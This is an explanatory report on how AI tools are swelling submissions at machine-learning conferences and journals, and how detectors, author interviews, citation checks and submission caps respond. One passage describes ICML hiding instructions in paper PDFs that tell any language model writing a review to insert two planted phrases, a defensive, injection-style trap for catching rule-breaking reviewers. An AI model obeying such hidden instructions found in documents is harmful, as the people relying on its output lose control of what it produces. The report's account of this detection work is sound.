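The AI Scientist, an automated system that Jeff Clune and his colleagues developed, produced a formally passable machine-learning paper within 15 hours for about $140, according to Scientific American. The system's problems included invented references, duplicated figures and a lack of rigour. At that price, 113 papers would cost $15,820, not much more than a team of four pays Algoverse at full price. There is no public evidence that anyone made Zhu's papers this way, and his former students describe months of work.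 But a long list of papers is now much weaker evidence of effort than when he began advertising his.

### How much of the growth AI caused

NeurIPS was already growing quickly before these tools existed. NeurIPS (2019) reported 6,743 submissions that year, four times as many as five years earlier, or growth of 32% a year. From 2020 to 2025, growth averaged 18% a year. AI is therefore not needed to explain the rise in NeurIPS submissions up to 2025, though the conference might have grown more slowly without it. ICLR's organisers also say that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could play a substantive part in research.

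Submissions depend on three quantities:

submissions = number of authors × average papers per author ÷ average authors per paper

AI tools can let people without training produce something that looks like a paper, help established researchers write more papers, and let one person do work that used to take a team.

The best evidence is about papers per author. Kusumegi's study identified researchers who had started using language models by signs of model-written text in their preprints, and estimated how their output changed. On arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, use of the models was associated with 36.2% more papers. The figure was 52.9% on bioRxiv, a server for biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which is mainly for the social sciences. The estimates varied with the detection method and the threshold for counting someone as a user, but remained positive in Kusumegi's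 checks.

These figures may overstate the effect of AI. Researchers with several projects nearly finished have more reason to try a writing tool, and would have published more that year anyway. A detector is also more likely to find AI text in at least one paper by someone who posts many. However, the effect may be larger now, because the study measured the effect of tools from before December 2025, and current agents can save far more time than a writing assistant.

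Even if the 36% rise is taken at face value, it would take ICLR from 20,000 submissions to only about 27,000. Reaching 60,000 would also require more than twice as many authors or much smaller teams.

Newcomers seem to account for a large part of the increase. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author with the publication record needed to serve as a reviewer, and the organisers expected a much higher share for 2027. About 40% of these 2026 papers had authors who had submitted more than one of them. ICLR rejected a quarter of the group without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The organisers say many of the group's papers were excellent.

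The growth in single-author papers at TMLR is better evidence of AI use than a count of new authors, which does not separate beginners with good ideas from people who asked an agent for a paper. If one submission in 20 had a single author before the surge, more than one in five would now. Growing popularity alone should attract new teams as well as new individuals, so it is hard to see why single-author papers would grow so much faster than team papers unless AI was replacing co-authors.

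AI tools were probably a minor cause of the growth in submissions at NeurIPS up to 2025 and the main cause of the tripling at ICLR since then. The number of trained researchers cannot have tripled in a year, and ICLR received 60,000 papers even though it had just limited submissions per author. Resubmissions also raise the totals, because a rejected paper is counted again at the next conference.

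### What a detector found at NeurIPS

The clearest figures on AI writing at a conference come from the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new experiments. The track allowed authors to use AI in their research but required people to write the papers, using AI only for copy-editing or similarly small changes. The organisers ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 of 969 papers, or 28.2%, scored 100%.

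Pangram divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability is above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of passages it flags. A paper that scores 100% therefore probably has AI text throughout, but people may have written many of its sentences.

Internal and external audits put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper among the 969. The organisers also tested 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. All predate ChatGPT, and none scored as high as 50%. With a sample of that size, the false-positive rate could still be up to about 2%, but even that would explain only 19 of the 273 papers.

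The result depends heavily on the length of the passages. With passages of about 100 words, only 2.2% of the papers scored 100%, and the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of the original scores may therefore have come from small amounts of AI text in long passages. But the shorter passages made the detector miss more AI text. The organisers tried it on ten position papers written by ChatGPT, and none scored 100%, though seven scored at least 90%. They still used the shorter passages for their decisions, to avoid accusing people wrongly.

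They also tested which kinds of AI help Pangram detects. They took passages from ten of the FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copy-editing, but it did flag text the model had written from a one-sentence plan. When the model completed a passage a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model wrote 20% or less of it. Ten passages are a small sample, but the results suggest that Pangram was unlikely to flag papers whose authors stayed within the rules.

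NeurIPS rejected 178 of the papers outright. For another 123, it told the authors to use the version history to show that people had developed and checked the content.

This track is not typical. Only 2.1% of the 2026 papers sampled from a different track, the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, scored 100%. But AI writing is spreading quickly there too, as the share of papers scoring at least 50% rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detection methods on arXiv papers and also found a substantial increase, with more AI text in reviews of earlier work than in other papers. Reviews and position papers seldom need new experiments, so a model can do more of the work.

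Many of Zhu's papers test existing models, as papers in the evaluations track do. The 5.6% figure suggests that extensive AI writing was still uncommon in such papers in 2025. Anyone could run a detector on Zhu's papers to check his description of occasional copy-editing. Such editing should rarely produce a high score, so many scores close to 100% would make his description hard to believe, while low scores would support it.

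### Asking the authors

Nihar Shah, who found the placeholder results, is a Carnegie Mellon University researcher and one of TMLR's editors-in-chief. During his turn handling new submissions, from 14 to 28 August 2026, he picked ten papers headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk to him first. 机器之心 describes the results in detail.

Shah wrote only that an editor would like to understand the paper better before sending it for review. One author withdrew the paper. Another replied that they were too busy, and a third arranged a call but did not join it. Shah met the other seven papers' authors, who included undergraduates, graduate students, university teachers and independent researchers. Most of the ten papers had a single author.

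He asked about basic matters, such as the problem the paper addressed, the meaning of its symbols and the results it claimed. He also asked about details, including particular formulas and the reasons for the design of an experiment. The seven conversations went as follows:

- For one paper, the author answered everything.
- For three, the authors could explain the general idea but had difficulty with the technical details.
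- For three, all by single authors, the author could not answer even the basic questions. Two of them seemed to have almost no real understanding of their papers, and the third could not find where the paper supported several key results in its abstract.

In two of these last cases, the authors sent written answers after the call, and Pangram scored both messages as 100% AI. In another conversation, an author explaining the data analysis unintentionally described p-hacking, trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

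Shah rejected all ten papers. The author who had answered every question admitted to a serious mistake in one of the main conclusions. Shah allowed only that author to resubmit, after correcting the mistake or narrowing the claim.

The interviews confirm that some people submit papers they do not understand, which had been hard to prove, but they give no reliable estimate of how many. Shah chose the papers informally, and only from those the journal already expected to reject. Even if he had chosen at random from that group, three out of seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 80%. Some authors may also have been nervous, or less fluent in spoken than written English. The group he chose from is large, though, because TMLR now rejects about 53% of submissions without full review, up from about 6% in 2023.

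Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers. At that rate, interviewing authors about all 60,000 submissions to ICLR would take at least 150,000 hours, or 75 years of full-time work. He and three colleagues have therefore developed greCAPTCHA, an automated system that writes questions about a paper and each author's claimed contribution to it. The author answers under supervision. For example, an author may have to explain a choice that the paper leaves unexplained, or say under what conditions the method would fail.

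In a trial, 31 researchers answered questions about one of their own papers and one they had not seen. A randomly picked score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly picked score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions were almost useless, because people could find the answers in the paper. One participant had a model explain the unfamiliar paper from start to finish beforehand but scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own.

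The system's lowest error rate was about 20%, so it might fail one genuine author in five. Some participants objected that they were asked about parts a co-author had done, and others worried that the system would disadvantage slow typists and non-native English speakers. From January 2027, TMLR will use it on some submissions to question their authors before full review.

The main charge against Zhu is about his contribution to the papers, so an interview would test it better than a text detector. Asking him about ten of the 113 papers, chosen at random, would be enough to show whether he can usually explain a study's design, what its main result depends on and what he changed.

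### AI-assisted work and poor work

Shah does not object to authors using AI. He used a language model himself to follow the papers he was discussing and learn some of their concepts. He wanted to know whether the authors could take responsibility for what they submitted.

Used well, AI can improve a paper. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an AI tool that gives authors private comments before they submit. After a trial at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had led them to run new experiments. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, but even a much smaller effect would be useful across thousands of papers.

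The organisers of STOC write that AI has also made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who do not understand the problem or know why anyone cares about it. Much of their concern is that such authors cannot answer questions after a conference talk or suggest what to try next, though a correct proof is still a contribution.

Whether readers can trust a paper of this kind depends on how they can check it. The *Survey of AI for Research v0* argues that a research agent should be judged by whether its claims stay within what the available checks can support, not by how independently it works. Experts can check a proof line by line, and a computer can sometimes check it completely. A table of chatbot scores, like those in most of Zhu's papers, is harder to verify because someone has to rerun the experiment. Fluent writing is little evidence that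 such results are right, whoever wrote it.

An author's understanding doesn't guarantee a correct result either. The only one of Shah's authors who could answer every question had still reached a wrong conclusion, and an author may submit a correct proof without understanding any of it. Editors therefore need to check both the author's understanding and the result, and the total work of each check grows when papers become easier to produce.

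TMLR's editors have responded by asking for more ambitious work. The journal has long expected a paper to go beyond a typical class project, and it will now count as a class project any research that someone could do by giving an AI agent a few generic prompts. Many Algoverse projects, such as testing a few models on a small new dataset, would probably not meet that standard today, even though in 2025 they took a team of students most of a term.

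## How reviewers judge AI papers and what they miss

Peer review at AI conferences is, as a whole, more careful than critics often say. Most papers get three or four reviewers, a round of replies from the authors and an area chair, although some reviews in the main tracks are cursory. Most reviewers probably spend a few hours on a paper, which is enough time to judge whether the idea is interesting and the comparisons are fair, but not to find out whether the experiments happened as described.

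### A few hours for each paper

Reviewers first bid for the papers they would like to read, and software matches them with submissions. In 2025, NeurIPS allowed five days for bidding and asked reviewers who felt unqualified for a paper to tell their area chair immediately. Some reviewers abuse bidding to influence the fate of particular papers. NeurIPS therefore relied less on bids that year and more on OpenReview's matching software, though the chairs thought this probably introduced other kinds of mismatches.

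Reviewing time varies between conferences. In 2026, ICML gave reviewers four weeks. Its main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each, based on figures in Kim, Deng and colleagues' *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). ICLR 2026 assigned reviewers an average of five papers each and allowed two weeks, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarises a report in Nature. Bharath Hariharan, ICLR's senior programme chair, called the load "much higher than what has been done in the past".

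Few conferences have measured how long a review takes. In a survey about ICML 2012, committee members reported spending an average of 28 hours on the whole process. Reviewers for ISMIR 2021, a smaller conference on music and computing, estimated three hours per review. At that rate, an ICLR reviewer with five papers would have needed 15 hours in two weeks, usually on top of a full-time job.

Reviewers score the paper and rate their own confidence. On NeurIPS's 2021 form, a confidence of 3 out of 5 meant that the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details, and a 4 meant that the reviewer was confident but not certain. The average confidence at ICML 2026 was about 3.6. ICML expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices. Under a rule like that, a conscientious reviewer could easily have missed the repeated values in the appendix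 of *EnDive*, the Algoverse paper on dialects.

Authors then reply, and when scores change, they usually go up. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised 30% of their scores on papers that reached a decision and lowered only 1.5%. A good reply can correct a misunderstanding, so many of these increases may be justified. But the chairs of NeurIPS noticed reviewers raising scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

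Area chairs are supposed to spot such problems, but each had about 14 papers at ICML 2026. Wilder, an area chair at NeurIPS, writes in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* that most reviews do not help him much in deciding whether to accept a paper, though he is grateful for a smaller number that are very informative. Conferences do punish the worst reviewers. In 2025 NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

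It is less clear that reviewing has become worse. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the median quality of reviews at AI conferences, although the median can stay the same while the worst reviews get worse. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICLR reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. ICLR kept the number of reviews per paper near four until 2026, then cut it to about three for 2027.

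### When two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the organisers picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

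The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report very similar results:

- The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1%.
- Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other turned down 50.6%.
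- Of the papers that one committee turned down, the other accepted 14.9%.

The first two figures are consistent because both committees rejected most papers, and those shared rejections count as agreement. The committees agreed far less about which papers were good enough to publish, and least about which were the best. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both.

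Committees can disagree without anyone being careless. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the disagreement. In 48% of the answers, the area chair or senior area chair considered the paper borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some committees had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

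Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also checked citations seven years later and found that scores correlated with citation counts among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognizing strong ones.

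The inconsistency already existed in 2014, so neither AI nor the conference's growth to almost 13 times as many submissions by 2025 can have created it. AI and growth may have made it worse since then, but two recent estimates differ on this. Both estimates use ICLR's public scores to simulate a second committee, because no conference has repeated the experiment since 2021.

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers the first set accepted at ICLR 2023, but only 47% at ICLR 2027. Choosing at random would give 32%. They attribute most of the drop to having fewer reviews per paper and a scoring scale with four levels instead of six, which left many papers tied at the cutoff. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear upward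 trend.

Much of the difference comes from the scores they used. Huang used final scores, which reviewers had revised after seeing each other's comments, while Arbuzov and colleagues used the first scores. Reviewers of the same paper agree more after discussion, but this does not show that their judgment is more accurate. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores hardly changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. Huang's method also underestimated disagreement when he tested it against that experiment. With withdrawn papers left out, it gave 21.9%, while the actual figure was 26.6%. First scores are therefore probably the better guide to a recent trend, although the evidence for such a trend is still a model's estimate.

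### The odds for a borderline paper

In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, a paper exactly at the cutoff has about a 40% chance of acceptance. If its authors keep submitting it, the chance of at least one acceptance in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. The table compares this paper with one that has a 15% chance each time, which was about the average in 2021 for papers that one committee had already rejected.

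| Attempts | Borderline paper, 40% each time | Weaker paper, 15% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 64% | 28% |
| 3 | 78% | 39% |
| 4 | 87% | 48% |
| 5 | 92% | 56% |

An author can submit a borderline paper to all three leading conferences in turn within about a year, and one of them will probably accept it. Acceptance takes 2.5 attempts on average. Each attempt gets nearly four reviews, and each review takes three hours, so reviewers spend about 28 hours for one acceptance.

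The calculation assumes that the paper stays the same and that each conference decides independently. Most authors revise a paper after rejection, which should improve its chances. But the right-hand column overstates the chances for later attempts, because 15% is an average over near misses and hopeless papers, and a paper that has failed four times is more likely to be hopeless.

Authors who know these odds have a reason to submit more papers and polish each one less. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) calls the result a "review death spiral", in which more submissions make reviewing noisier and noisier reviewing gives sloppy submissions a better chance of acceptance. A programme that submits dozens of papers a year benefits from this noise, intentionally or not, because reviewers will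 accept a few of its weaker papers by chance.

More reviewing would help only a little. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that going back to 3.9 reviews per paper at ICLR 2027 would take about 50 more working years of reviewing. It would raise the share of accepted papers that were truly among the best 32%, by the reviewers' shared standard, from 58.5% to 60.8%.

### Reviews written by language models

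In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). He offered a reward on social media to anyone who could scan the conference's papers and reviews for AI-generated text. Pangram, the detection company whose software NeurIPS later used on position papers, did the scan. It classified about 15,900 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half of the reviews.

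False positives can explain very few of the 15,900 reviews flagged as fully AI-generated. Pangram ran its detector on reviews from 2022 and found that it mistook about one human review in 1,000 for a lightly AI-edited one. The company has an interest in reporting a low error rate, but even a rate ten times higher would account for fewer than 800 of the 15,900. A more serious problem is that some of the flagged reviews may contain a person's own judgment, reworded by a model. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on about 50,000 reviews, in which the detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written after a model had polished them.

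ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In its first response, ICLR promised to use detectors only to find suspicious cases and to act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Penalties could include rejecting the reviewer's own papers. The chairs then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. In *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, ICLR says it will remove reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work, but does not give a number.

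This was a sensible way to treat uncertain evidence, but it added work for area chairs in an already difficult year. During the discussion period, someone had used a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the names of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors' replies and assigned new area chairs to judge how each discussion would probably have ended.

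### Two rules on AI at ICML

ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions, tested whether rules about AI change what reviewers decide. It had two policies for main-track reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Kim and colleagues ran two randomised comparisons, using only authors and reviewers who had agreed to either policy. In the first, they switched a random tenth of 16,877 papers to the conservative policy. These papers had an average score of 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 6 and an acceptance rate of 27.0%, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for the rest. In the second, they randomly assigned policies to 1,920 reviewers and compared the scores both groups gave to 940 papers. The average difference was 0.002 points (95% confidence interval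 −0.067 to 0.071).

The rules therefore had almost no effect on average scores, but this does not show that AI has no effect, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. Pangram classified only 48.2% of sampled reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group.

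If Pangram was right, the policy changed whether AI was involved in only about 13 reviews in 100, so the average for all 100 would show only a small part of any effect on those 13. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by 0.128 gives the range for an affected review. AI could have changed its score by up to about half a point in either direction, which is a lot near the cutoff. If the survey answers were accurate, the difference in AI use was much bigger, 91.5% against 22.5%, which would limit the effect to about a tenth of a point. The truth is probably in between, since people who broke a ban have a reason not to admit it.

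The averages could also be equal because a model makes some reviewers more generous and others harsher, and the changes cancel out. The experiment did not measure whether reviewers found real errors. Area chairs rated the reviews of papers under the permissive policy slightly higher, but those reviews were about 7% longer, and length explained roughly half of the difference in ratings.

To catch reviewers who broke the ban after agreeing to it, ICML also hid instructions in each PDF telling a language model to include two phrases, picked at random from 170,000, in any review it wrote. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML rejected 497 papers because the author responsible for reviewing in return had broken the rule. The chairs estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They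 also acknowledged that the method was easy to avoid and would mainly catch people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its answer. The 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those under the ban, are the clearest evidence of cursory reviewing at a main conference.

### References to papers that do not exist

Reviewers have also failed to catch hallucinated citations, which are references that a language model invented or garbled. GPTZero checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers in the NeurIPS 2025 main track. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses GPTZero's data, counts 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those checked. Each paper had three to five reviewers, so the 53 papers got through a total of 159 to 265 reviews.

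Hallucinated references have appeared at other conferences too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers, including workshop papers, from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. It found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference, half of them from EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) cites a search of 2.5 million papers on four research archives that found about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025 alone.

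If a paper cites an invented reference, none of its authors looked the reference up. That is a reason to doubt how carefully they checked everything else, although the results may still be correct.

Reviewers miss these references because they seldom look for them. Checking 50 references at a minute each would take almost a third of a three-hour review, and invented titles often sound plausible and list real researchers as authors. Software is much better suited to the first check. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used a system that extracted the references from every submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web.

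The system raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucination and let authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 papers that year for all kinds of violations, about 4% of submissions, and partly attributed the high number to hallucinated references. The human checks were worthwhile, since *Testing Our Foundations* found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were definite hallucinations.

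### AI as a reviewer

Some editors now want AI to do part of the reviewing openly. Since July 2026, TMLR has given every submission one AI-generated review alongside the usual human ones. The AI review covers only soundness, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims. This suits the journal because soundness is the most important test in TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*. The other main tests are whether some readers would be interested and whether the paper is clear.

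Google's Paper Assistant Tool checks papers before authors submit them. For ICLR 2027, each author could have one paper checked, and reviewers never saw the result. Andreas and colleagues report in their announcement that 94% of participants in an earlier trial at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, found the comments helpful, and 85% said their paper had become clearer. Google staff co-wrote the announcement, and the figures reflect participants' opinions, not the number of errors found. Andreas and colleagues also warn that the tool may flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

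AAAI, another large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions, but complained that the AI misread some equations and tables, could not tell important problems from small ones, and wrote too much. Wilder thinks language models now judge soundness better than the average reviewer does, because they are better at finding errors in proofs and code and at noticing departures from standard experimental practice.

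*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) objects that conferences are automating parts of review before anyone has tested the systems properly. Popularity with authors is a poor test. A better one would be to plant known errors in papers and count how many the AI finds and how many correct passages it wrongly criticises. Reviewers who answered ICML's survey raised other worries, including that AI reviews would all contain similar opinions and that authors would start tailoring their papers to a model. Even so, 53.9% of respondents supported some kind of trial of clearly labelled AI reviews, and 29.9% opposed one.

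Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, propose using AI mainly to save reviewers' time. A model would first turn back papers with basic faults. Submitters would then rank short summaries of each other's papers, and only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes a little over half the expert hours and selects better papers. The result depends on an untested assumption that people can judge a summary about as reliably as today's reviewers judge a full paper. Most rejected authors would also get no written comments.

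TMLR's approach seems the safest for now. When an AI points out a possible mistake, a human reviewer can check it, but an AI's score for a paper's importance is only another opinion.

### What reading cannot reveal

Reviewers are best at judging what is on the page. They can notice a missing comparison, a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence or an idea that someone else has already published, but they still miss many such problems. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which organisers inserted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older test in which researchers resubmitted papers to journals that had already published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly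 for serious flaws in their methods.

Reviewers could have caught several of the mistakes in Algoverse papers by reading patiently, without special equipment. *MiSCHiEF*, the image-and-caption test, says that models "consistently" did better on one task, but its own table shows that they did not. Reddit users say they found identical numbers for two opposite conditions in another paper, which a reviewer could have noticed by comparing the columns.

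Reviewers at the main conferences see anonymous copies, so they cannot notice that one person is an author of dozens of submissions or ask what he contributed. Conferences have good reason to keep this anonymity, because it protects unknown authors from bias in favour of famous ones. But because of it, even excellent reviewers could not have tested Farid's main charge against Zhu.

Reviewers also usually cannot tell whether an experiment took place. *Execution and Evaluation* notes that ICLR does not rerun the experiments in papers that report benchmark scores, the kind Algoverse teams mostly write. Someone who invented a believable table, or whose program ignored a setting, could pass several careful reviews. In *PaperBench*, trained researchers could not replicate a paper even in 48 hours, 16 times as long as a typical review takes.

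One person spending a day on each of the 5,290 papers in the NeurIPS 2025 main track would need about 21 working years. AI agents can already run experiments, so they could do some of this work if conferences required authors to submit working code and raw outputs. Rerunning the code would expose reported results that the code never produced, but not invented data, because a program processes false data the same way as real data.

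## Limits on how much one author may submit

Reviewers at most AI conferences don't see authors' names, but the organisers do and can count each person's submissions. A growing number of conferences set a maximum per author. Some instead ask each paper's authors to supply a reviewer.

Some conferences capped submissions per author before the dispute over Zhu. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists six conferences with a cap for 2025. IJCAI, a general AI conference, first set a limit of ten papers per author in 2018. AAAI introduced the same limit in 2023, and KDD, a data-mining conference, set a limit of seven in 2024. Organisers who added rules in 2026 attribute them to the growth in submissions and to AI-generated papers.

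### Flat caps

The simplest rule gives every author the same maximum. ICLR limits each author to 20 papers for its 2027 conference. Authors had to register abstracts by 11 September 2026 and upload full papers five days later. ICLR said it would flag anyone over the limit at the abstract stage and, if they were still over it at the final deadline, reject the excess papers at random. Nobody can add or remove an author after the abstract deadline, so from then on an author over the limit can get under it only if papers are withdrawn.

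CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, allows each author to submit up to 25 papers for 2027, and its programme chairs reject any beyond that without full review. STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, allows five. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* presents the limit as a way to give its committee enough time for meaningful discussions.

A cap of 20 papers affects few authors, since ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% submitted more than that the year before. Many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference's, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers still doubt that anyone could do a meaningful share of the work on as many as 20, and Farid said something similar about Zhu's 113. The organisers were thinking of a single deadline, while Zhu's papers were spread over a year, but most of his 89 workshop papers were due within a few weeks of each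 other.

The organisers set the cap this high to protect junior researchers, who cannot always decide whether the head of their group is a co-author. In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah (2026) objects to flat caps in general for a similar reason, arguing that once a senior co-author reaches the limit, a junior researcher may be unable to submit even one paper.

The usual reply is that no laboratory produces that many good papers for one venue. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) limits authors to three submissions in any twelve months, with a fourth on request. Its editors know of nobody who has recently published more than three articles there in a year. But a cap can reduce a laboratory's acceptances even when it has far fewer good papers than the cap allows. A group with 25 papers, each with a 30% chance of acceptance, would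 expect 7.5 acceptances, but only six if it dropped five papers at random. It would lose less by dropping its weakest papers, which is what the AJPS editors hope authors will do.

Random rejection can also hurt people who kept to the limit. Suppose the limit is one paper, and a director submits one paper with each of two students, who submit no others. Rejecting either paper brings the director within the limit but leaves one student with no submission. Cao and colleagues prove that in some cases with three or more authors, no method of choosing papers can avoid this.

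Choosing carefully which papers to reject can still reduce the harm to co-authors. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the cap is ten and an author has 11 papers, one of them with a co-author who has no other submission. Rejecting any of the other ten would spare the co-author's only paper, but a random choice would reject it one time in 11. One rejection can also bring two authors within the limit if they share the paper. Li, Song and Zhang (2025) report in *Accept More, Reject Less* that a better method of selection could have avoided up to 19% of rejections under such limits in 11 years of ICLR data. It would help less with a director like Zhu, because many of his papers have student co-authors who probably have no other submission.

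### One paper for newcomers

ICLR and CVPR have each added a second limit for 2027. An author may be on at most one paper that has no eligible reciprocal reviewer. A reciprocal reviewer is an author with enough of a publication record to be required to review in return for submitting. At ICLR, one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals qualifies an author. CVPR counts only full journal articles and main-track conference papers, not workshop papers.

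ICLR's evidence for the rule is the poor record of such papers at its 2026 conference. It rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. If ICLR rejected few other papers without review, a paper of this kind was a little over a third as likely to be accepted as the others. Some were excellent, so a complete ban would have been a mistake.

The limit is easy to avoid. It counts papers per person, which encourages newcomers to work alone. Four newcomers who write four papers together may submit only one, but if each writes one alone, they may submit all four. A team can also avoid the limit by adding one qualified author. ICLR's organisers admit that this gives qualified researchers a reason to offer gift authorships. They say they are watching for such arrangements and ask people to report them. The cap of 20 is partly meant to prevent this on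 a very large scale.

Newcomers without connections are worse off than those who know a published researcher. The organisers also expect the rule to constrain established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with several good papers waiting for resubmission. They reply that everyone can still submit one paper and the limit gives all papers a better chance of a fair review. This seems reasonable for a student with one project, who loses nothing under the limit.

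Qualified authors must do some reviewing, though not in proportion to what they submit. At ICLR, anyone on three or more papers must review at least six. At three reviews per paper, someone with 20 papers would need about 60 reviews from other people but would have to write only six, although co-authors might write additional reviews.

### TMLR's yearly budget

In June 2026, the journal TMLR announced yearly quotas that use Shah's formula. Every author starts the year with an allowance, and a submission uses less of each author's allowance if it has more co-authors. Shah reasons that a team of nine shares the responsibility for one paper's reviews, while a sole author has all of it.

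TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set two values. Someone who always writes alone may submit two papers a year, and someone who always writes in teams of nine may submit nine. The budget is therefore 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

cost = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

The number *p* controls how quickly the amount a paper takes from each author's budget falls as the team grows. Nine papers by a team of nine must use up the budget of 2 exactly, so the sum in brackets has to be 4.5 for nine authors, which makes *p* about 0.539. For three authors, the sum is 1 + 0.69 + 0.55 = 2.24, so a paper takes 1 ÷ 2.24, or 0.45, from each author's budget, and each author can submit four such papers a year. TMLR doubles the budget for its reviewers and action editors.

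| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 7 | 15 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

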